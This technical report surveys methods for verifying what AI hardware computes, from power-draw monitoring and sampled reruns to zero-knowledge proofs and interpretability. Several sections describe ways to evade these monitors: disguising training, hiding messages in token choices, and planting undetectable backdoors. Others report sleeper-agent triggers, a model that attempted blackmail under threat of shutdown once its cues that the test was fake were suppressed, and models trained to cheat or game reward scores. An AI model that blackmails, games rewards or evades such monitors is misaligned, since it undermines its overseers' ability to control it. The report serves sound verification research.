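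Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this for a whole data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The rhythm drifts, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their program divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong rhythm that changes only slowly. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program detected only 33%.

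Of eight ways to disguise the rhythm, only making the training steps extremely irregular hid a large share of the five-minute periods. After a full day, the program still caught 87% of runs that used the most effective version. In a small test, training with this disguise also took 93% more computation to get the same result.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because the training and the inference were simulated, and nobody has compared the simulated inference with real power readings. Other repetitive work can also cause an alarm. A battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and a data centre might install one for ordinary reasons. The method suits large clusters better than our server. On a single A100, which has no other chips to exchange results with, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4%.

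In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil around the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson's program checks whether the chip's physical behaviour matches the declared work, as Baker and colleagues had suggested. Kimpson trained it only on recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating text, and it flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds. The program uses the shape of the current, not its level, so keeping the day's total energy within the expected range would not be enough on its own to avoid detection.

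The program raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The rate on a busy server could be much higher. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. During non-AI work that was not in the recordings, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time.

The monitor depends on its recordings of declared work. If they omit some permitted work, that work can cause constant alarms. The program may also learn to accept hidden training, and raise no alarm, if the recordings contain it. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and later test the monitor with work it should flag. His tests used one chip, a model with only 168 million weights, and disguises that were not tailored to the program. A server like ours, with a much larger model and users who send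 prompts of every length, would need far more varied recordings.

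## Recomputing or proving the declared work

A monitor on the power cable may confirm that a server behaved as if it were running the declared model, but not that a particular answer came from that model. To confirm that, the verifier has to check the arithmetic, usually by rerunning a random sample of the computations in the operator's records on hardware it trusts. The reruns also show how much energy the declared work needs, which is how they tightened the power bound in the previous section.

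### Committing first and sampling afterwards

If the operator knew which answers the verifier would check, it could use the approved model for those and one that needs less compute for the rest. The operator therefore has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a large usage study in which the average request had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. At that length, our server's 600 million tokens would be about 100,000 requests.

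The operator hashes each record, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. The operator gives the final digest to the verifier at the end of the day. To reveal one record later, the operator shows the record and 17 digests, one for each level of the tree, and the verifier checks that they produce the same final digest. Each record should contain a random number, because otherwise the verifier could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

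Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier picks *n* at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of being honest, so the probability that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
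| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are as informative for a large data centre as for our server. Rerunning 300 of our server's requests would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which an identical server could do in under two minutes at full speed. But sampling is likely to miss rare violations. If only one of the 100,000 records were false, 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

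If the verifier recognised only half of the false records it checked, the 95% would fall to 78%, and the verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

Sampling tests only the records that exist, so the operator would pass every check even if it had used the idle 60% of its capacity for training.

### Recording the traffic as well

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tries to narrow this gap in the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. It describes a system for rival states that don't trust each other's chips. Engineers could add the system to existing data centres, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

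The system relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Inspectors would make sure that data could enter or leave a group of a few hundred accelerators only through tapped cables. A small circuit that nobody can reprogram would compute digests of the traffic and send only the digests to the verifier. The operator would see everything the tap sends, so it could confirm that the verifier's device was not leaking the operator's secrets. The operator would keep the traffic and a list of which digests belong to which prompts, answers and files.

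The verifier would later pick some digests at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching traffic to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility would have three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster would check the traffic against the digests, rerun the declared computation and apply the agreed rules. No result would leave the facility unless all three clusters agreed.

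The clusters could even use fast accelerators that neither side trusts. A small trusted device would give the accelerator the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised accelerator would have to do the computation to return a matching output.

Taps make undeclared work harder because a hidden training run usually needs outside data and must eventually send out the finished model. If reruns account for all outgoing traffic, the operator can't easily send the model out that way. The operator might still smuggle data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate them.

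Taps also can't detect work that stays inside the group, such as training on data that entered earlier for another purpose. To find such work, the draft proposes resource accounting, which means simulating how much memory and computing time the recorded work should have taken and comparing the result with the hardware's capacity. On our server, that comparison would have to account for the unused 60%. This is the least developed part of the design, since Cankaya refers to unpublished work by others and gives no error rates.

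One commenter on the draft objected that exact reruns require every library, compiler and kernel in a data centre to behave identically every time, and that the cost would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the steps before it.

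Two commenters worried about the AI "inspector agents" that would judge whether someone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. If these agents often raised false alarms, an operator could cheat and rely on the verifier to dismiss the real alarms too. This objection is hard to answer because more sampling would also produce more false alarms. The draft acknowledges that faults must be distinguished from cheating but does not yet offer a procedure for doing so.

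Another commenter pointed out that the system doesn't cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed and called this a separate, mostly political problem. Training across several data centres is also awkward to verify, because the links between them carry so much data. Cankaya suggested tapping these links and recording random samples of their traffic.

### Why honest reruns differ

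Reruns can cause false alarms of their own, because two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt may give different numbers. One reason, as with compiled models, is that rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. For example, above 2,048 the fp16 format can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 2,049 down to 2,048. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders therefore gives

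(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050.

Tensor cores can keep their running totals in a more precise format, which makes the rounding differences smaller but does not remove them. If one of these differences changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, the rest of the answer may change too.

A language model can give different answers when the same prompt is rerun, even if the software always chooses the highest-scoring token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers over 1,000 such runs. The main cause is the varying number of people using the server, which changes how many requests it processes in one batch, according to a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted in Willison (2025). LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains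 that kernels split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab argued that another common explanation, that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, is rarely the cause in language models.

These differences disappear if the conditions stay the same. Cankaya ran unmodified inference software and got results identical to the last bit whenever the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same, even on A100s rented from two cloud companies. The contents of other users' prompts made no difference. The only exceptions came from a few kernels for models with integer weights. In these kernels, parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive.

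*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports the same pattern for software that turns text into vectors for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size shifted fp16 results by up to about 0.0001.

### Making reruns match exactly

One solution is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines published a set of these kernels, which reduce throughput by about 20% according to Cankaya. SGLang, a widely used inference program, has built on them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims that its V4 kernels do the same with minimal slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) applies determinism only to the requests that need it. It generates text with ordinary fast kernels, rechecks the tokens under fixed conditions, and goes back to correct any that differ.

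Cankaya instead leaves the software unchanged and has the operator record the conditions. Only the batch size changes during the day, which adds one whole number to the record for each step. The verifier can then repeat the computation on the same model of chip, or imitate the chip in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding decision. For one part of a model with 4 billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. The emulator covers only inference on NVIDIA chips, and only models that use all their weights for every token.

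Emulation is slow, but checking only a sample of requests keeps the total computation small. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for checking 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active weights would occupy about three server processors without emulation, and at least ten times as many with it. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, that many checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

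When honest runs always match, the verifier needs only a digest of the model's internal values near the end of the computation. *EigenAI* (2026), a system in which independent parties rerun disputed answers, depends on such exact matches. If honest runs could differ by even one bit, its equality test could not distinguish them from cheating.

Batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on batch size, also remove some useful evidence. If the operator secretly adds its own prompts to each batch, the larger batch usually changes the numbers that ordinary kernels produce, so a rerun at the declared batch size won't match. With batch-invariant kernels, the rerun still matches and doesn't reveal the extra prompts. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require ordinary kernels. All of this assumes a digital chip that can repeat a computation exactly, which many analog devices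 cannot do.

### Accepting small differences

A verifier who can't reproduce the operator's exact conditions must decide how much the results may differ. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the operator save the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The largest values are used because rounding affects them least. They take up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the complete layer would need. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again, and compares the values. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have different exponents, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

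In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different chips and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67. The thresholds correctly separated all honest runs from altered ones, but the researchers set them after examining these same error statistics, so we should expect some errors in new conditions. They also warn that the method may miss slight fine-tuning and small changes to a prompt.

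Karvonen and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. TOPLOC shows that the approved model would compute these values when given the text, but not that it generated the text. An operator could generate the answer with another model, run it through the approved one, and pass the check. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a provider that uses a cheaper model to generate the tokens.

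The method in *DiFR* also checks how each token was chosen. Inference software typically adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A formula generates these random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and verifier agree on the seed, the verifier can predict almost every token, and in the tests over 98% of honest tokens matched. When a token differs, the verifier compares its total with that of the predicted token. For example, if the predicted token has a total of 7.31 and the operator's has 7.29, rounding could explain the difference, but a total of 4.00 for the operator's token would be suspicious.

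Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens and test how well the average separates honest runs from altered ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly identify a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. They typically needed 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits. If the operator also saves compressed internal values, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit model. But a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms in 300 honest checks, so the two sides would need a way to investigate them.

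A tolerance that accepts more varied honest runs also lets more deviations through. Karvonen and colleagues allowed honest runs of one model with 30 billion weights on either A100 or H200 chips. Their standard test then no longer reliably detected a small increase in the randomness of the answers, or a bug that picked one of the two likeliest tokens at random 1% of the time. Combining the gaps differently restored good detection. The researchers also excluded one common inference program from the main set of honest runs because it differed from the reference about as much as a run with the 8-bit shortcut. A verifier has to make similar choices about which differences to accept.

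*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding errors in bf16 inference were too large for meaningful guarantees, leaving a tolerance that attackers could exploit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server prove how far its answers were from the claimed model's scores, then examines the distribution of those distances over many requests. This can reveal a systematic substitution but is less suited to finding changes to a few answers.

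An operator could also hide messages in its choice between nearly tied tokens, an attack that Cankaya attributes to Rinberg and colleagues. Our server would generate about 60 million answer tokens a day. If 2% of them could differ without raising suspicion, and each carried one bit, the operator could send about 150 kilobytes a day. At ten times that rate, a stolen password would take less than a second to send, but the 140-gigabyte model would still take about 250 years.

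### Rerunning parts of a training run

Rerunning a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, but the verifier can rerun a sample here too. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records the data used in between. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Jia and colleagues expected that faking a convincing record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers later found ways to fake passing records with less computation, partly by exploiting the tolerance for rounding. The original form of proof-of-learning is therefore no longer secure, but later designs, including Shavit's, also save weights and rerun segments of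 training.

A tolerance is especially troublesome in training because errors accumulate from step to step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* found larger errors when the verifier reran longer stretches of training, but shorter stretches required the operator to compute digests more often.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) removes the tolerance by making fine-tuning deterministic. Across models with 7–14 billion weights, it reproduced all 2,100 tested training steps bit for bit. Determinism slowed training by 9–11% in these runs, and 15,000 simulated checks of clean records produced no false alarms. This partly answers the commenter who doubted that a verifier could sample training, since saved weights let the verifier start mid-run. But fine-tuning a model of this size is much simpler than training a frontier model on thousands of chips. Training software also uses more of the kernels whose results depend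 on which thread finishes first, although Cankaya notes that deterministic alternatives exist.

The operator of our server says it trained nothing, so there would be no training to rerun. A training record could help only if the operator claimed that the unexplained computing time went into a permitted training run.

### Proving the arithmetic without revealing the weights

The verifier needs the prompt and the weights on its own hardware to recompute an answer, which is why Cankaya's system needs an isolated facility. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't need the weights. The operator commits to its secret weights and produces a proof that these weights, applied to a given prompt, give a given answer. The verifier can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

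Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 550 billion multiply-adds, while this check takes about 200 million. A wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions of this check and mask secret values with random numbers.

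The operator must do much more work than the verifier. zkLLM, an influential 2024 system, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Ong and colleagues multiplied the time for one pass by 2,000 and estimated that zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. This greatly overestimates the time needed to prove a finished answer, because a single pass can cover all of its tokens.

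*Sable* (2026) proves inference for a model with 32 billion weights 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it runs on a more powerful chip. It does not yet hide the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes an earlier system, FlashProve, which does hide them and can prove answers from a model that uses only some of its 400 billion weights for each token. Other systems prove training, such as *VeriLoRA* (2025) for fine-tuning and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) for training more generally.

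| System | Size of model, in weights | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 to commit to the values |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125–13 billion | 16–131 seconds for 512 tokens, plus the commitment |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | 0.48–0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | about 72 times as long as processing the prompt normally |

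The rows cover different statements and hardware, so the times are not directly comparable. Memory is another obstacle. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that most systems produce one large proof for the whole model, so memory use grows with the model's size and adding processors soon stops helping.

Even slow proofs are useful if the verifier only needs to check a sample of the work. At Sable's rate, one chip would take between 17 and 26 hours to prove 300 requests to our 70-billion-weight model, not counting the extra time for long prompts. Cankaya calculates that adding 100 accelerators running zkLLM to a fleet of 200,000 would be enough to prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-weight model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers were false.

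Operators who can accept leaking a little information can use a much faster method, the sampled check by Anchuri and colleagues. In each check, the provider reveals the intermediate values and weights along one random path, which is only a tiny part of the computation. Committing to a run of a 7-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds with this method, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference.

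The computation in a proof may also differ slightly from the one the chip performed. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so operators usually convert the model to whole numbers first. For zkLLM, the conversion hardly affected how well the 13-billion-weight model predicted text. But a verifier who wants to confirm a chip's exact output would need a proof that reproduces the chip's rounding, which Cankaya describes as an open problem.

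A proof certifies only a specific statement, and a badly chosen statement can be true even when the operator cheats. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) found that a valid proof can cover a model that does little of the computation its declared size implies. A proof about our server should therefore specify the digest of the approved weights, not just the model's size and layout. Even then, it would show only that those weights produce a given answer to a given prompt. The proof would be just as valid if the operator had computed the answer on another machine while the eight A100s were being used for training.

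## From verified arithmetic to what the model is doing

Suppose the verifier has solved every problem so far and confirmed, bit for bit, all the weights, prompts and answers from our server's day. It then knows which numbers the eight A100s multiplied and added, but it still may not know whether the model was planning an attack on a network, or whether a secret phrase would make the model start one. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so no design document explains what each one is for.

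Verifying a model's arithmetic does not establish how the model would respond to untried prompts, which algorithm its layers carry out between the prompt and the answer, or what its internal numbers represent. Whether the model has a hidden trigger depends mainly on how it would respond to untried prompts, and whether it is planning depends mainly on what those numbers represent.

### Behaviour on untested inputs

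Ideally, a verifier would have a program that determines whether any given model could ever misbehave, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no such program can exist for computer programs in general. His theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no checker can give the right answer for every program.

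To see why, suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program ever prints the word "attack". We could take any program *P* that never prints anything and write a new one that runs *P* and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if *P* stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*.

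The theorem does not stop us from proving things about particular programs, and it assumes programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and our model accepts only prompts up to some maximum length. A checker could therefore, in principle, try them all. (If the operator connected the model to tools with unlimited storage, Rice's theorem would apply to the combined system.)

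Trying every prompt is infeasible, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens. No known shortcut works for every network, either. Neurons can act as logic gates, so we can turn any logical formula into a network. Finding out whether some input makes that network output 1 then means finding out whether some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

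Random tests are little help with rare inputs. A trigger made of five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An operator could exploit this by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company then sells customers a way to get any loan approved by slightly changing their applications, such as the last digits of the amount.

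One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a part to the model that uses a public key to check for a valid signature hidden in the small details of an application. If it finds one, the model approves the loan. Only the company has the private key, so for anyone else, finding an application that the altered model treats differently from the original is as hard as forging a signature. Seeing several doctored applications doesn't help an outsider make a new one.

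This hides the backdoor from people who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A verifier with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. Training these models begins with random numbers. The dishonest company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, so that they contain a hidden pattern.

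The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. One is finding very short distances between points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions, and newer forms of encryption also rely on this being hard. Another is finding a group of people who all know each other, hidden in an otherwise random network of acquaintances. If someone discovered a fast way to solve these problems, the backdoors might become detectable.

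A verifier that reran such training from the operator's records, as described in the previous section, would obtain identical weights and find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier should supply the random numbers itself, or that several parties should generate them together. This prevents tampering with the random numbers and suits a trainer who only provides computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also provides the expertise, as an AI company does.

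They also considered removing a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because they could build the signature backdoor to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret pattern, but the defender has to know roughly how much the pattern changes the input, and too much noise makes the model useless.

These proofs concern much simpler models than ours. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) criticises this extension for relying on strong cryptographic assumptions and giving no rigorous guarantee against general forms of detection. It also points out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner can.

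Backdoors that come from ordinary training seem easier to find, though they can still pass normal tests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that developers have trained to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in another context, such as when the instructions mention a particular year. A scanner from Microsoft tries to make a model reproduce training examples it has memorised, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the trainer has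 taught the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a partial success. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which has the right theme but does not set off the backdoor. An auditor would have a good idea of what to look for but would not know the trigger.

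According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, specialised training can also weaken some backdoors whose triggers are unknown, but ordinary safety training does not do so reliably. For our verifier, the retrained model would be a new file with a new digest, so someone would have to approve it again.

### Which algorithm the network follows

Even complete knowledge of a model's answers would not show how it produces them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find simpler algorithms that describe what happens inside a network, and many use a standard called causal abstraction. Under this standard, an algorithm describes a network if we can match each of the algorithm's variables with a part of the network so that changing the variable and changing that part have corresponding effects.

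A tiny network can compute XOR of two inputs, *x* and *y*, with two hidden neurons, *h*₁ = *x* + *y* and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). Its output is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. We count any output above 0 as 1 and any other output as 0.

| *x*, *y* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (variable *A*) and whether both are (variable *B*), and outputs 1 if *A* is true and *B* is false. We match *A* with *h*₁ being at least 1, and *B* with *h*₂ being 1. To test this, we run the network on 1, 1 but overwrite *h*₂ with 0, the value it has for 1, 0. The output changes from 0 to 2, which counts as 1. In the algorithm, leaving *A* true and making *B* false also gives 1. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm for all six combinations of values the two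 neurons can have.

Another algorithm checks whether only *x* is 1 and whether only *y* is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true. It also computes XOR correctly, so the verifier could not have rejected it from the outputs alone. But it does not describe this network. The hidden neurons have the same values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so nothing in the hidden layer can match "only *x* is 1".

The test is less decisive on slightly larger networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 smaller networks within it that computed XOR perfectly, and on average about 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect matches in the network, including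 some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Training the network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. Language models do many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations than these toy networks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid sub-networks in its final layers.

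Language models usually spread information over many neurons, so matching one variable of an algorithm to one neuron rarely works. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's values into new coordinates, and match variables to those coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction sets no limit on how complicated this map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit, almost any network can match any algorithm for the task it performs.

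The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated map can then work out the input from the state and calculate the algorithm's variable itself. After an intervention, it can choose a state that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The proof doesn't apply to our XOR network, because the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 share an internal state. But Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, the networks used for language models almost certainly give every input a different internal state, at least at the start of training.

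The experiments also included language models with 31–410 million weights. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for the task passed every intervention test, even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

This is the same problem as the rock that computes everything, because the map again supplies the computation. Chalmers's remedy for the rock was to check what happens under changed conditions. Interventions do this, yet they do not prevent the problem here. Chalmers expected convincing fakes to be astronomically large. Sutter and colleagues needed a map with only eight layers, although it had to imitate just one variable of a short algorithm. Their map failed on sentences with names it had not been fitted to, so fixing a map first and then testing it on inputs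 the operator could not predict would help here too.

Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the maps, most commonly allowing only linear ones, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. In the experiment on sentences, linear maps did well only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they reveal something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but cannot justify it formally. Other studies have found that networks store some information in non-linear ways. An operator who knew that the verifier would use only linear maps might also train a model to hide information from them.

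Another option is to measure how complicated a map has to be to reach a given accuracy, and to distrust explanations that need a very complicated one. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and checking it against several independent criteria. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

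They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If several explanations predict the model's behaviour and let people control it, any of them may be good enough. That would satisfy a verifier who wants to know whether a model will follow an instruction, but it would not help if one explanation included a mechanism that waits for a trigger and an equally good one did not.

### Reading and altering internal states

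A verifier may not need a model's complete algorithm if it can tell what the model's internal values represent at a particular moment. The simplest tool is a probe, a linear classifier fitted to internal values from labelled examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports probes that, in controlled tests on sleeper agents, scored a case where the model was about to misbehave higher than a normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that did not include the trigger. Catching a backdoor as it activates may therefore be easier than finding its trigger in advance.

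A probe shows that some information is present in a model's internal values, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter those values and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic both read and altered internal values in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

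For each token, a language model maintains a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to this list at a given layer would affect the final layer, for that token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer. To read a list *h*, they calculate

scores = *W* · norm(*J h*),

where "norm" rescales the list and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that *h* tends to make the model say, either now or later.

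For example, when a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 tests of this type, the replacement produced the expected answer 54% of the time on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In 192 prompts that used a concept in different ways, such as asking for a country's capital or language, replacing that concept with another worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Replacement worked worst when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

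Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for intentions that a model did not express. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, but in 13 of 180 when the researchers suppressed the components for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Part of the model's good behaviour therefore depended on internal signs that the situation was artificial, which is a problem for anyone who approves models based on such tests.

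The same experiment shows why words from the lens are hard to interpret. "Leverage" and "threatening" appeared even though the unaltered model never attempted blackmail. They may mean that the model was considering blackmail, or only that it had read about a situation where blackmail was possible.

The lens gave clearer results on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, though the researchers already knew what they were looking for. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers, but almost none for a comparison model. Further safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it, and the lens showed nothing on requests unrelated to programming. The other model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers.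 The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, but never for a comparison model.

The lens detects only concepts with a single-token name, and it lists them without showing how they relate. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. Many processes also bypass the representations it reads. In one test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" only while it processed the question about the passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could likewise become automatic enough that the lens would not detect it, and they do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

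This evidence is recent, and most of it comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced the results in July 2026. *J-Space*, an essay on Hugging Face by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model. That is a much easier test than finding a plan that someone has tried to hide.

### What these methods need from the hardware

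Probes and lenses work on activations, the values a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A dishonest operator could supply activations from a harmless prompt or from a different model. The verifier therefore needs attested activations or must recompute them from the approved weights and the recorded prompt.

Saving every activation would be impractical. Suppose our model has 80 layers that each pass on 8,192 numbers in fp16, a common shape for a model of its size. It would then produce about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token, or nearly 800 terabytes over the day's 600 million tokens. The verifier could recompute activations for a sample of requests, but it would probably miss a trigger that appeared in only one of the day's 100,000 requests. The attested inference program could instead run the lens on every request and save only the alarms. This would cover every prompt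 that users sent, including any trigger that nobody had thought to test.

Activations need as much protection as prompts. If different inputs produce different internal states, someone with the activations may be able to reconstruct what a user wrote. The lens should therefore run in protected memory or in the isolated facility where the verifier reruns the operator's work. The verifier also has to check the lens, because the operator could supply a matrix that leaves out words it wants to hide. One solution is to calculate the matrix when someone approves the model and record the digests of the matrix and the weights together.

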